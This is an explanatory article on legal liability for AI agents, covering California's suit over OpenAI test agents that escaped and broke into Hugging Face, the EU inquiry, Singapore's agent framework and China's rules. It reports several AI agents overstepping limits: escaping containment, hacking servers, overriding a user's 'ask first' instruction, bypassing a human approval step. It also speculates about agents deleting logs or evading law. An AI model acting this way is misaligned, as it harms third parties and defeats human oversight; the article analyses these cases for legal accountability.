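The United States has no general AI statute like the EU's, so when an AI agent does damage, authorities have to use whatever state or federal law fits. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the attack.

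In the flight errand, the provider and the user can blame each other. In this case, no user had asked for anything. OpenAI trained the models, designed the test and set the agents to work, so it has almost nobody else to blame.

The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face. News Made Clear's *California sues OpenAI over AI test safety after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face found the agents had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Stanciuc's *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (2026) lists the Wikimedia Foundation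 and Australian government websites among the others affected.

### What California claims and what it wants

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The state alleges that OpenAI responded mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted documents. The state's suit in San Francisco Superior Court makes two claims.

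Under the first, OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning a harmful condition that affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The traditional examples are smoke and blocked roads, but California courts have applied the concept more broadly. In 2017 an appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes even though they knew it was dangerous, and the companies later settled for $305 million. The ruling depended on that knowledge, which may explain why the state stresses that OpenAI *knowingly* tested dangerous models.

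OpenAI could reply that a break-in at one company is not an injury to the public. The state answers that any computer connected to the internet could be next, and the 80 other incidents make this more than speculation. Still, courts have sometimes resisted applying nuisance law to new problems. In 2021 a California trial judge rejected a nuisance claim against several opioid manufacturers.

The second claim relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it deliberately removed safeguards for the tests and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. This looks like the easier claim to prove, because a court can compare the company's statements with its records without extending an old doctrine. But a general assurance about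 careful testing is not a promise that no agent will escape, so the claim will depend largely on the exact wording of OpenAI's statements.

California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and remove the danger. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the risky practices, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. An internal test earns nothing directly, so the court would first have to decide which profits came from it.

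The state also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation, and the total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. Counting one for each of 80 incidents would produce a penalty of $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If the court counted every misleading message to customers, the total could be enormous. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, based on a count of individual misleading communications.

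None of this money would compensate Hugging Face, which would have to bring its own claim.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since the attack and to its stronger safeguards. The complaint may be fair, since Anthropic's agents have also got into outside systems. But the argument could hurt OpenAI in court, because a risk that every major lab has identified is foreseeable. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

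### What California's autonomy statute removes

California's lawyers dismiss talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and call the attack "entirely foreseeable". Foreseeability matters so much because state law now bars a simpler defense.

Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law firm Baker Botts calls the rule "narrow but targeted". The legislature passed it as Assembly Bill 316, and the governor signed it in October 2025, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025). It took effect on 1 January 2026.

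It is certainly narrow. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) found no case in which a defendant had won with this argument, and its example of a failed attempt was Air Canada's chatbot. The statute also creates no new right to sue. A plaintiff still has to prove every part of an existing claim, such as negligence, and the defendant keeps these answers:

- **Causation.** Something other than the AI caused the harm, or it would have happened anyway.
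- **Foreseeability.** Nobody could reasonably have expected harm of this kind.
- **Comparative fault.** Someone else, possibly the plaintiff, was partly to blame.

A company cannot argue in court that its agent acted by itself, but the second answer lets it argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. For software that chooses its own steps, these two arguments are nearly the same.

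The legislature seems to have changed its mind on this point. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes an earlier analysis, according to which the bill was meant to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce then objected that the bill might keep out evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. The Senate added wording to protect such evidence, according to the California Legislature's later analysis. The result is close to the position of the UK's expert panel, which also makes an exception for unforeseeable acts.

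OpenAI would have trouble using this defence because, according to the complaint, the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. A small provider whose agent does something bizarre for the first time would have a better chance.

In the flight-booking example, the statute would help the traveller a little. The provider could not argue in a California court that the agent alone chose the $900 ticket, though it could blame a vague request or a fault in another company's model. The statute does not change the liability cap in the provider's terms, which is usually the bigger obstacle.

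The word "used" means the statute also applies to people with personal agents. Suppose a Californian asks an agent to complain about a late repair, and it posts a false claim that the plumber steals from customers. If the plumber sues, the user cannot argue in defense that the agent wrote the post by itself. The user can still try to show that nothing suggested the agent would invent a crime, and that its provider was mostly at fault. The rule is hard on users, who have far less control over the software than the provider does, but without it the plumber would have to identify the responsible company before suing anyone.

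### What federal law adds

The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that few American laws or court decisions refer to AI agents explicitly. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 does mention "electronic agents", and it protects contracts they make if their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Courts must decide when it is. Federal payment law limits some losses, and federal medical rules affect agents that handle prescriptions, but neither was written for AI agents.

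The Federal Trade Commission, which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, says its existing powers are enough. It had not brought a case over an autonomous agent by July 2026, according to *Every Jurisdiction Is Building Regulatory Architecture Not Designed for Agents* (Nair, 2026), an article that appears to be AI-written. A provider that advertised spending limits that its agent routinely exceeded would be a natural first target.

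In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. California's autonomy statute would also be difficult to challenge, because it only removes a defence and places no requirements on products. The laws on nuisance and unfair competition are not AI laws. The order therefore threatens state rules on how companies build or disclose AI much more than a user's ordinary claim against a provider.

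According to Baker McKenzie, the June 2026 order directs the Justice Department to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack, and it mentions agents that obtain data illegally. The order does not change the criminal law. Prosecutors are likely to pursue a thief who plants hidden instructions to take over someone's personal agent, but not a case in which an agent overspends.

The order's reasoning may not apply to the attack on Hugging Face either. The federal hacking statute that Amazon used against Perplexity punishes intentional access, but California does not claim that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack. The state's two civil claims do not require proof of such an instruction.

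The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began work in early 2026 on how to secure and identify agents. Final guidance is not expected before 2027, according to *The Federal Agent Regulation Gap* (Nair, 2026). NIST's guidance is usually voluntary, but it could still help the traveller. If it recommended enforcing spending limits in ordinary code and a provider relied on the model to enforce them, the traveller's lawyer could cite the guidance as evidence of what a careful company does.

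Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, was preparing what could be the first federal bill on personal agents, according to PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026), which relies on a report in The Information. The draft covers the confidentiality of users' information and whether companies such as Meta and Google may slow down other companies' agents. A Senate aide gave the example of someone who wants an outside agent to buy from Facebook Marketplace. In 2025, Warner reintroduced a bill that would let people appoint agents to act for them on social platforms.

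Such a law would matter a great deal in disputes like Amazon's with Perplexity, because the user's permission might then count even if the website objected. The report does not suggest that the bill would decide who pays for an agent's mistake. Easier access without clearer liability could even lead to more unwanted purchases.

General AI laws can fit agents poorly, as Colorado's does. The state's 2024 statute targeted discrimination by automated systems that help decide matters such as jobs and loans. Nair describes the revised version, SB 26-189, as focused on disclosure when AI materially influences a "consequential decision". That rule could help a tenant rejected with the help of a landlord's software, but it would be of little use if the tenant's own agent sent the application to the wrong landlord. Booking a flight is also unlikely to count as a consequential decision.

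### Fifty sets of rules or one

Supporters of state law argue that states can respond quickly. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. According to the California Department of Justice, Bonta opposed the ban because he believed such fast-changing technology needs the flexibility that states can offer. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. The suit against OpenAI supports Bonta's argument, since California could act within four months of an incident that no legislator had described in advance.

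The Assembly committee also argues for leaving much of the work to courts. It cites the judge Frank Easterbrook, who argued in 1996 that cyberspace did not need its own body of law because general principles could solve most of its problems. Courts also rule on events that have already happened, so they don't have to guess what agents will do, as a legislature does. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and few people will sue over $600. Even the committee, which supported the bill, accepted that the usual principles may be hard to apply when nobody can trace an agent's action to a human choice.

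Part of the case for a federal rule is that an agent's work can cross state lines. One booking might involve a traveller in Alabama, a provider in California, a bank in Delaware and an airline in Texas. Whether the agent had authority to use the traveller's credit card already depends on state law, so two people with the same agent and the same loss can get different answers in different states. Large companies can afford to study fifty sets of rules, but a start-up may not be able to. If a California judge ordered OpenAI to change how it tests its models, the order would also affect people everywhere, most of whom can't vote in California.

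OpenAI has taken this reasoning further in a separate case, arguing that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president, according to *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, an article by the plaintiff in Scientific American. The plaintiff replies that neither has done anything to regulate AI. That is an overstatement, given the executive orders, but Congress has not decided who must pay when an agent causes harm. Until it does, accepting OpenAI's argument would leave injured people with no rule to rely on. Judges have applied the duty of reasonable care to new machines for well over a century without waiting for Congress to regulate each one.

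One possible compromise follows payment law, where the Electronic Fund Transfer Act sets minimum protections nationwide and lets states protect consumers further. A federal statute on personal agents could likewise set minimum protections, such as a rule on who bears the loss when an agent exceeds a recorded spending limit, and leave negligence and nuisance to the states. Nair reports that the Great American AI Act, introduced in June 2026, concentrates on the most advanced models and does not address agents specifically. Congress could therefore pass a national AI law and still leave cases like the $900 ticket to state law.

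### The European Commission's inquiry

The European Commission is examining the same attack under the AI Act. Its AI Office has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats this as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The Anthropic inquiry concerns a model that gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report. The AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient.

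| | California | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Law | General laws on nuisance and unfair competition | AI Act duties for developers of the most capable models |
| Main legal doubt | Whether unsafe testing is a public nuisance | Whether the Act covers tests before a model's release |
| Possible payment | $2,500 per violation, plus profits | Up to 3% of yearly worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
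| Position in early December 2026 | Suit filed, no ruling on the allegations | Replies under review, no formal investigation yet |

The European Commission was assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could begin in December or slip into January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

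*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers agents that escape during a test. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and OpenAI was testing experimental versions of its models. The exemption does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase fits a planned trial outside the laboratory better than an accidental escape.

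The Commission has a better argument in the Act's rules for models with systemic risk, which require developers to reduce serious risks from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Mentioning development would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. OpenAI could answer that the duty covers only the development of models it later sells, so the Commission might have to show how the experimental versions were related to OpenAI's products.

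A second difficulty is that the duties already applied in July but the Commission could not yet fine developers for breaking them, so OpenAI could object to a fine for what it did then. The Commission could avoid much of that dispute by focusing on later conduct, such as how fully the company reported the incident and whether it fixed its test environment.

The AI Act gives the Commission a clear advantage over California because it lets the Commission fine a developer for incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, even if the developer broke no safety duty. Bonta has had to make OpenAI's limited response to his subpoenas part of a lawsuit that may take years. But Hugging Face would get no compensation from a European fine either, and the new Product Liability Directive does not cover a company's own losses.

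## Singapore's framework for agents and its test case of an agent that hacks a server

Two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, lawyers in Singapore analysed a similar but smaller case in which an AI personal assistant breaks into a cloud company's servers to book a class. Singapore has no general AI statute like the EU's. It gives companies voluntary guidance on running agents, and victims mostly have to rely on ordinary contract and negligence law.

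### What the framework asks of a deployer

Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development and information, launched the guidance in Davos on 22 January 2026, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), her ministry's announcement. A revised version followed in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is for organisations that deploy agents, whether they build the software or buy it. It has four parts:

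1. Assess and limit the risks in advance. The deployer considers how bad an error would be, how likely it is and whether anyone could reverse it, then gives the agent only the tools and data it needs.
2. Make people accountable. The deployer decides which teams and suppliers are responsible for what, and has a person approve high-stakes or irreversible steps. It also checks that reviewers aren't just clicking "yes", for instance by tracking how often they reject a request and how fast they answer.
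3. Add technical controls. The deployer tests whole workflows before release, introduces the agent gradually, and keeps monitoring it afterwards.
4. Help users act responsibly. Users need to know what the agent can do, what data it sees and whom to contact when it fails. Employees also need enough training to do the work themselves if the agent breaks down.

A company that ignores all this faces no penalty under the framework, though a court could still take the advice into account.

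Dayos, a business software company in Singapore, contributed one of the clearer examples. It used an agent for its IT helpdesk after scoring each kind of request on how severe an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, on its own, and a reviewer later audits a sample. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a repair that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes.

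Such a scheme depends on how well the company judges which actions are reversible. Dayos counts password resets as fully reversible, but if the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset does not undo whatever the impostor has already read.

Google and three Singapore government agencies also tested agents that fill in applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need. It sometimes treated these details as relevant, or treated all the information it had as required. An approval step might not catch this, because a form with too much information still looks complete.

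The government added to its guidance in October 2026 with a starter kit for testing agents, released after reports of agents acting in unintended ways (Chee, 2026, *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*). It also introduced an accreditation scheme for companies that test AI, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026). CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) suggests that more measures may follow.

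### Alice's midnight booking

The hacking case comes from the IMDA working group's discussion paper on legal responsibility. The group's members included employees of OpenAI, Meta and Google. The paper covers only private law and makes no policy recommendations, as Rahmat Lim's *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* (2026) notes.

In IMDA's hypothetical, Alice uses a personal AI assistant from Company Y. She gives it a link to a document, hosted by cloud provider Z, that contains her name, phone number and card details. With every new task, she tells the assistant to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact step. Y's terms forbid illegal uses, warn that the agent may act unexpectedly, and make users responsible for what it does.

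Alice asks the assistant to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. At midnight Z's service is down for maintenance, so the assistant cannot open the document. The assistant hacks into Z's servers, even though Z has industry-standard security. The break-in prolongs the outage, which costs Z money. It also accidentally makes other people's documents public, and some of those people lose money to identity thieves.

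The assistant's written reasoning shows that it recognised the hack as a high-impact step. It would normally have asked Alice, but it concluded that she was asleep and the class might soon be full.

The group also heard about a real case that makes this scenario more believable. A coding agent had fixed a bug and needed approval from the head of engineering, who was off work in another time zone. The agent found a way around the approval step and released the fix.

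### Who owed the victims a duty of care

In Singapore, a claimant in negligence first has to show that harm was reasonably foreseeable and that the relationship with the defendant was close enough to create a duty. Policy reasons can still defeat or narrow that duty. The group generally agreed that carelessness by any of the companies, or by Alice, could foreseeably harm Z and its customers. A close enough relationship is harder to establish, because Y had no dealings with Z or its customers, and a duty to them would almost be a duty to everyone.

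Some members replied that control can create the necessary closeness, because whoever decides how an agent works and where people can use it should have possible victims in mind. A court could limit this duty so that it is owed only to the operators of systems that the agent uses. That would protect Z, but perhaps not the people whose documents leaked.

These claimants are in a better position in Singapore than in England or most American states in one respect. Singapore's courts apply the same test to purely financial losses as to physical damage, so claimants don't face a separate obstacle like the one facing the car rental firms in the PocketOS case.

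Alice may have the closest relationship with Z. If she is a customer of Z and Z's terms forbid break-ins, Z could sue her for breach of contract, usually without having to prove that she was careless. The court would then have to decide whether the agent's break-in counts as hers.

### What reasonable care would have required

The group identified what each party controlled, then asked what a careful party would have done with that control. The table summarises the group's list and adds the defence each party would probably raise.

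| Party | Controlled | Reasonable care might have required | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Training, safety tests, built-in limits | Training the model to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts; disclosing where it falls short | It could not foresee every use of its model |
| Tool supplier | The browser software | Perhaps blocking websites known to be harmful | The tool did what it was built to do |
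| Company Y | The agent's design, tools and approval steps | Testing whether the agent obeys users and avoids illegal acts; adding safeguards if it does not | It warned that agents can act unexpectedly |
| Alice | Her instructions and supervision | Telling the agent to ask first; keeping an eye on it | She did tell it, and she cannot watch it all night |
| Z | Its own security | Industry-standard protection | It had that protection |

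The people whose documents leaked are missing from the table because they controlled nothing except where they stored their files.

Y looks the most exposed to liability because it seems to have relied on the model to obey Alice's instruction to ask. IMDA's framework recommends enforcing approvals outside the model where possible, and refusing an action by default if the approver can't be reached. That default would have protected Z's servers, though Alice would have missed her class.

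Y could fairly answer that a rule in ordinary code can stop a payment above a limit but can't easily recognise a hack, which may consist of the same clicks and typing as a booking. But the agent had written that the step was high-impact, so a second program reading its reasoning could have paused it. The framework suggests using agents to monitor other agents in this way.

Y's warning to Alice is a weaker defence. Disclaimers can limit the scope of a duty, but Z never agreed to Y's terms and may never have seen them.

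The group disagreed about the model developer's responsibilities. Some members would expect it to deal only with general risks, such as invented answers and data leaks, because it cannot anticipate every use. Others stressed that nobody has more control over the model, so the developer should build strong protections and tell other companies about the remaining weaknesses. The second view seems right for this case, because a model that breaks into computers is dangerous in almost any product, so not knowing about Alice's class does little to excuse the developer.

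For Alice, the group proposed the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". She probably met it by telling the agent to ask first. Expecting her to watch the agent constantly would defeat the purpose of having one.

Later official advice makes Alice's position slightly worse. In November 2026, soon after Muse became available in Singapore, three agencies warned people not to give personal agents their card details and to make agents pause before significant actions. They added that users may be liable for what an agent does, depending on the circumstances, according to EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* (2026). Alice followed only the second piece of advice. But the agent also needed her name and phone number from the document, so it might have hacked Z even if the document had contained no card details.

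Members also asked whether companies like Z should protect themselves against agents specifically, for example with tests that distinguish people from software. They thought the answer could depend on whether Z knew agents were visiting or wanted them to, and could change as agents become common. If Z's security was inadequate, a court could reduce its compensation, and Z might have to pay the people whose documents leaked.

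### Proving what caused the hack

The agent's reasoning helps Alice. If it is accurate, a more carefully worded instruction would have made no difference, because the agent understood the instruction and overrode it. But a court should treat that reasoning with caution, as it should any model's account of itself.

It is harder to link the hack to a failure by Y or the developer. Suppose Y carelessly skipped 1,000 ordinary test runs, and its agent hacks something once in every 100,000 tasks. Those tests would have had about a 99% chance (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰) of missing the problem, so Z could not show that running them would have prevented the hack. A test that recreated the situation, with a deadline and a user who does not answer, would be much more likely to reveal the problem. Z's lawyers should therefore argue that Y failed to run this kind of test, rather than that it ran too few tests.

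Some members thought it might be impossible to find out what went wrong inside a trained model. No fixed number of examples makes a model properly trained, so a claimant can hardly prove that the developer used too few. Others replied that courts already divide blame in complicated cases and can adapt the rules gradually. They are probably right about dividing blame once the facts are known, but that does not help a victim of identity theft who cannot afford an expert to establish them.

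### Foreseeing the harm but not the hack

The type of harm must be foreseeable, but the exact way it happens need not be. The leading case on this rule is *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), in which workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in and an explosion burned him. Nobody could have expected the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so the boy won.

Members applied this distinction to a trading agent that steals from other people's accounts. The company running it may not foresee theft, but it can foresee that the agent might lose money through bad trades. On this view, theft is an unexpected manner of causing a foreseeable type of harm, financial loss, so the company remains liable.

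The argument is too hasty, because bad trades cost the company or its customers money, while theft hurts strangers. Both are "financial loss", but a company that expects bad trades has not necessarily foreseen theft.

Much depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a cover fell into a vat of molten liquid, which erupted and burned a worker. The English Court of Appeal held that the employer could have foreseen a splash but not an eruption, so the worker lost. It is difficult to explain why the explosion in *Hughes* counted as just another way of burning someone while the eruption did not.

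Alice's case could likewise go either way, depending on how broadly the harm is described. The harm looks unforeseeable if it is described as identity theft after a booking assistant hacks a server. The group thought hacking was arguably an abnormal escalation for an assistant meant for everyday chores. But if the harm is described more broadly as a data leak and an outage, it is familiar. IMDA's framework lists data breaches and disruption to connected systems among the main risks of agents, so a provider would now struggle to call them unforeseeable. The hack itself has also been foreseeable since the attack on Hugging Face.

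Some members went further, arguing that everyone knows agents are unpredictable, so anyone who builds or uses one has foreseen and accepted the risk that it will do something unexpected. If courts accepted this argument without limits, every harm would count as foreseeable, and the foreseeability rule would not exclude any of them. The group recognised this problem and thought foreseeability would remain an issue unless someone defined a type of harm.

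### When everyone was careful

Under the law of negligence, nobody has to pay Z if nobody was careless, even if Z can establish a duty. Suppose the evidence shows that the developer trained its model not to hack and disclosed its known weaknesses. Y tested the agent with silent users and tight deadlines, and added a monitoring program that failed only this once. The browser software worked, and Alice gave her usual instruction.

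Z therefore bears the cost of its outage, and the people whose documents leaked bear their losses from identity theft. The law firm Hogan Lovells says the loss in such cases "currently falls where it lands". The identity theft victims could try suing Z, but its security met the industry standard, and Singapore's data protection law also requires only reasonable protection.

That is a harsh result for people who never used the agent. The group suggested that a future rule might take into account how benefits are spread along the chain, what the companies disclosed and how reasonable it was to rely on the agent. The first factor favours the victims, because Y and the developer earn money from an agent that works while its user sleeps and the victims get nothing from it.

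### Paying without proof of fault

Common law already has a narrow form of strict liability. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a reservoir flooded a neighbouring mine, and the reservoir's owners had to pay although they had not been careless. Some members likened a runaway agent to the escaping water. Others did not want to classify agents as "dangerous" things. The rule also concerns land, so it would fit software poorly.

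The group then considered a new regime in which the model developer, the provider and any deployer would share liability. A victim who lost S$5,000 could claim all of it from any of them. The company that paid could recover a share from the others, based on how much control each had. Because disputes over these shares could take a long time, the law might name one company to pay first, chosen for its finances or its closeness to the case, and Y would be the natural choice here.

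The main advantage is that the companies, rather than the victims, would have to trace an error through training, design and use, and the companies hold the evidence. They would also have a reason to sell more narrowly designed agents with better safeguards. People might trust agents more if somebody clearly had to pay.

One objection is that the liability could be almost unlimited, since an agent can leak the data of millions of people through a single server, while the number of mines a reservoir can flood is limited. Companies might stay out of some markets because they could neither predict nor insure such losses.

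Another concern is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else pays. Users might supervise their agents less, and a company that invested heavily in safety would owe as much after an accident as one that had not. The point about users has some merit, but the law could keep them liable for their own carelessness. The point about companies is weaker, since a safer agent should cause fewer accidents and so cost its provider less in total. Some members also replied that even careful companies release agents knowing the agents are unpredictable.

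The group discussed several compromises. They would have quite different effects on Alice's case.

| Compromise | Z | People whose documents leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability only for high-risk uses | Probably nothing, because booking a class is low-risk | Probably nothing |
| A cap on the amount | Part of a large loss | Much of their losses, unless very many people share one cap |
| A limit on how many steps the victim is from the agent | Covered, because the agent attacked Z directly | Covered only if the limit extends to a second step |
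| Strict liability only for consumer products | Covered if the rule depends on who uses the agent | Covered on the same condition |
| A presumption of fault that companies can rebut | Paid unless the companies prove they were careful | The same |

Limiting strict liability to high-risk uses would miss this case, because the danger came from the agent's abilities, not its errand. A presumption would solve the problem of proof but leave victims unpaid when everyone had been careful. A cap combined with a two-step limit looks more promising, since victims would get something and insurers would know the most they could owe. The EU's new strict liability rules would not help, because they cover neither leaked data nor a business's own losses.

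Members disagreed on whether strict liability suits agents. Most thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases, but acknowledged that consumers would have trouble proving their claims. They suggested studying quicker dispute procedures and record-keeping duties, which would at least make small claims more feasible.

### Making the agent itself answer

All these rules assume that a person or company pays. Other proposals focus on the agent itself, and the mildest is registration. On 4 November 2026 Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's parliament, proposed a national registry where others could check an agent's identity and permissions. Jasmin Lau, a senior minister of state, supported the aim but said the government would first build on industry standards before assessing whether a registry was needed. AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026) quotes Lau as saying, "Agents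 can act for us, but they cannot answer for us."

Several narrower projects are under way. The Monetary Authority of Singapore is developing a system to verify an agent's identity and authority before a financial transaction. IMDA and several technology companies are exploring whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents. A registry within government will record which officer is responsible for each agent.

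A registry would help Z if the assistant had identified itself while using the service. But an agent can break in without showing its credentials, so Z might still need Y's logs. Even if the registry identified Y, Z would have to prove that Y was liable.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that tracing agents to people is necessary but not enough. Agents will increasingly make decisions that nobody reviews, and they can split into copies that disappear once a task is done. Threatening Alice with liability could not have stopped the hack, because she was asleep. The law should therefore also give the agent a reason to behave.

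Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. It would have identifiable human owners, but AI systems would run it. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secure digital certificate authorizing it to act for the A-corp, and could give other AI systems limited permissions. The A-corp would own the money and computing power that these systems need to pursue their goals. If it had to pay damages, it would have less of both, so its managers would have a reason to prevent harm and supervise the systems under them.

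If an A-corp had run Alice's assistant, Z could have sued the A-corp and claimed its assets. However, under the proposal, an action taken without the certificate does not legally count as the A-corp's own. That works for contracts and loans, but an agent can hack a server without a certificate, so a separate rule would have to make the A-corp liable for what its agents do without one.

The proposal also faces the old objection that it treats software as a person. Arbel and colleagues answer that their case is practical and does not require AI to be conscious. It does require agents to respond to financial losses roughly as companies do, and whether they would is an empirical question. Alice's assistant weighed the risk that the class would fill up against the benefit of asking permission. A similar agent that aimed to keep its funds might not hack the server, or it might hack it and delete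 the logs.

They also consider two larger dangers. An AI system might obey the law only until it became powerful enough to ignore punishment. And if A-corps succeeded in business, AI systems could gradually take control of much of the economy from people.

A more immediate problem for victims is that an A-corp might have almost no assets from which to compensate them, which is close to Chesterman's objection to treating software as a legal agent. A law could require every A-corp to hold minimum assets or insurance, but it could just as easily require Y to insure its assistant. Z would then be paid without the software having to own property. Other sanctions aimed at the AI, such as withdrawing its permissions, might prevent another hack but would not compensate Z.

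## ByteDance's phone agent and the rules for agents in China, Japan and South Korea

Chinese regulators had a real product to study, whereas IMDA's working group had to invent Alice's assistant. On 1 December 2025 ByteDance, which owns TikTok, launched an AI agent that was built into a phone and could operate the phone's other apps. Some of China's largest payment and messaging apps blocked it within days, and in 2026 the government began issuing measures on agents. Japan has mostly explained how its existing liability law applies to AI, while South Korea has a general AI statute.

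### A phone that taps its own screen

The agent is part of Doubao, ByteDance's AI assistant, which had 172 million monthly users in September 2025. It first appeared on the Nubia M153, which sold in limited numbers for 3,499 yuan (about $495), according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance in Talks With Smartphone Makers to Embed AI Assistant* (2025). ZTE's role was mainly to manufacture the phone, according to Caixin Global's *ByteDance Riles Smartphone Ecosystem With AI Pitch* (2025), so ByteDance was the agent's provider.

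A user told the phone what they wanted, and the agent opened the apps it needed, read the screen, and tapped and typed until the task was done. It could download apps, place orders and make calls, according to the technology site ManilaShaker. Unlike Perplexity's Comet, which works inside a browser, this agent was part of the phone's operating system and could see whatever any app displayed, including private chats and bank balances.

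By 3 December WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, was logging users out with a message about an "abnormality in the login environment". Two state-owned banks, Agricultural Bank of China and China Construction Bank, told customers in their apps to switch the agent off before continuing (Yicai Global's *WeChat, Some Chinese Banking Apps Block Access to ByteDance's New AI Agent*). The payment app Alipay and the shopping app Taobao also restricted the agent. People could still use these apps by hand, although some reported frozen accounts after letting the agent try to use them.

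The apps' operators cited security. The agent imitated human taps, which set off controls against automated activity, according to Singapore Polytechnic's *Why ByteDance’s AI Phone Hit a Wall* (2025). Sacks's *China’s Agentic AI Controversy* (2026) explains that banks could not distinguish the agent's actions from the customer's. If hidden text on a web page had tricked the agent into sending money, the bank would have seen only taps on the customer's own phone.

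Others saw a fight over customers, as in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said the phone had "taken a bite out of someone else's cake". Tencent had already blocked links from rivals' office apps in 2020. Security and competition were probably both real motives. The banks' warnings are the better evidence of a security problem, because banks don't compete with ByteDance for shoppers' attention.

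ByteDance soon withdrew the most contested functions. On 6 December it said the agent would no longer collect the rewards that apps offer people for daily activity, according to Tech Edition (2025). It also stopped the agent from using banking and payment apps and from playing competitive games. ByteDance said it did not store users' activity on its servers or train AI on it. Some people were still worried because a viral video had shown one user's bank balance appearing on other devices logged in to Doubao.

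A source quoted in TechNode's *ByteDance denies reports of regulatory meeting over Doubao AI phone* (2025) said media reports that regulators had summoned ByteDance's executives were untrue. Industry contacts told Sacks that regulators wanted to watch the phone in use before deciding what to do. A Chinese research institute tested agents on six smartphones and found that they used accessibility features, designed for people with disabilities, to read the screen and act without notifying the user. Some agents left these features on after hailing a taxi.

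### What China issued in 2026

| Measure | Issuer | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation Opinions on agents, 8 May | The internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry | Policy guidance, with no penalties |
| Guide to deploying and using agents safely, July | Secretariat of the national cybersecurity standards committee | Voluntary |
| Self-discipline pact, 4 November | Twenty organisations, including Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and ByteDance's Douyin | Voluntary promise |
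| Notice on devices with built-in agents, 6 November | The industry ministry (MIIT) | Binding in practice, through the permit that phones need |

The Opinions are the broadest of these measures. In China, documents of this type rank below statutes and regulations, and mainly tell officials and companies what the government wants. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* contains an English translation of them. Item 6 calls for clear boundaries between decisions that only the user may make, those that an agent may make with the user's authorisation, and those that it may make by itself. Users keep "the ultimate decision-making authority", and agents must not go beyond what the user authorised.

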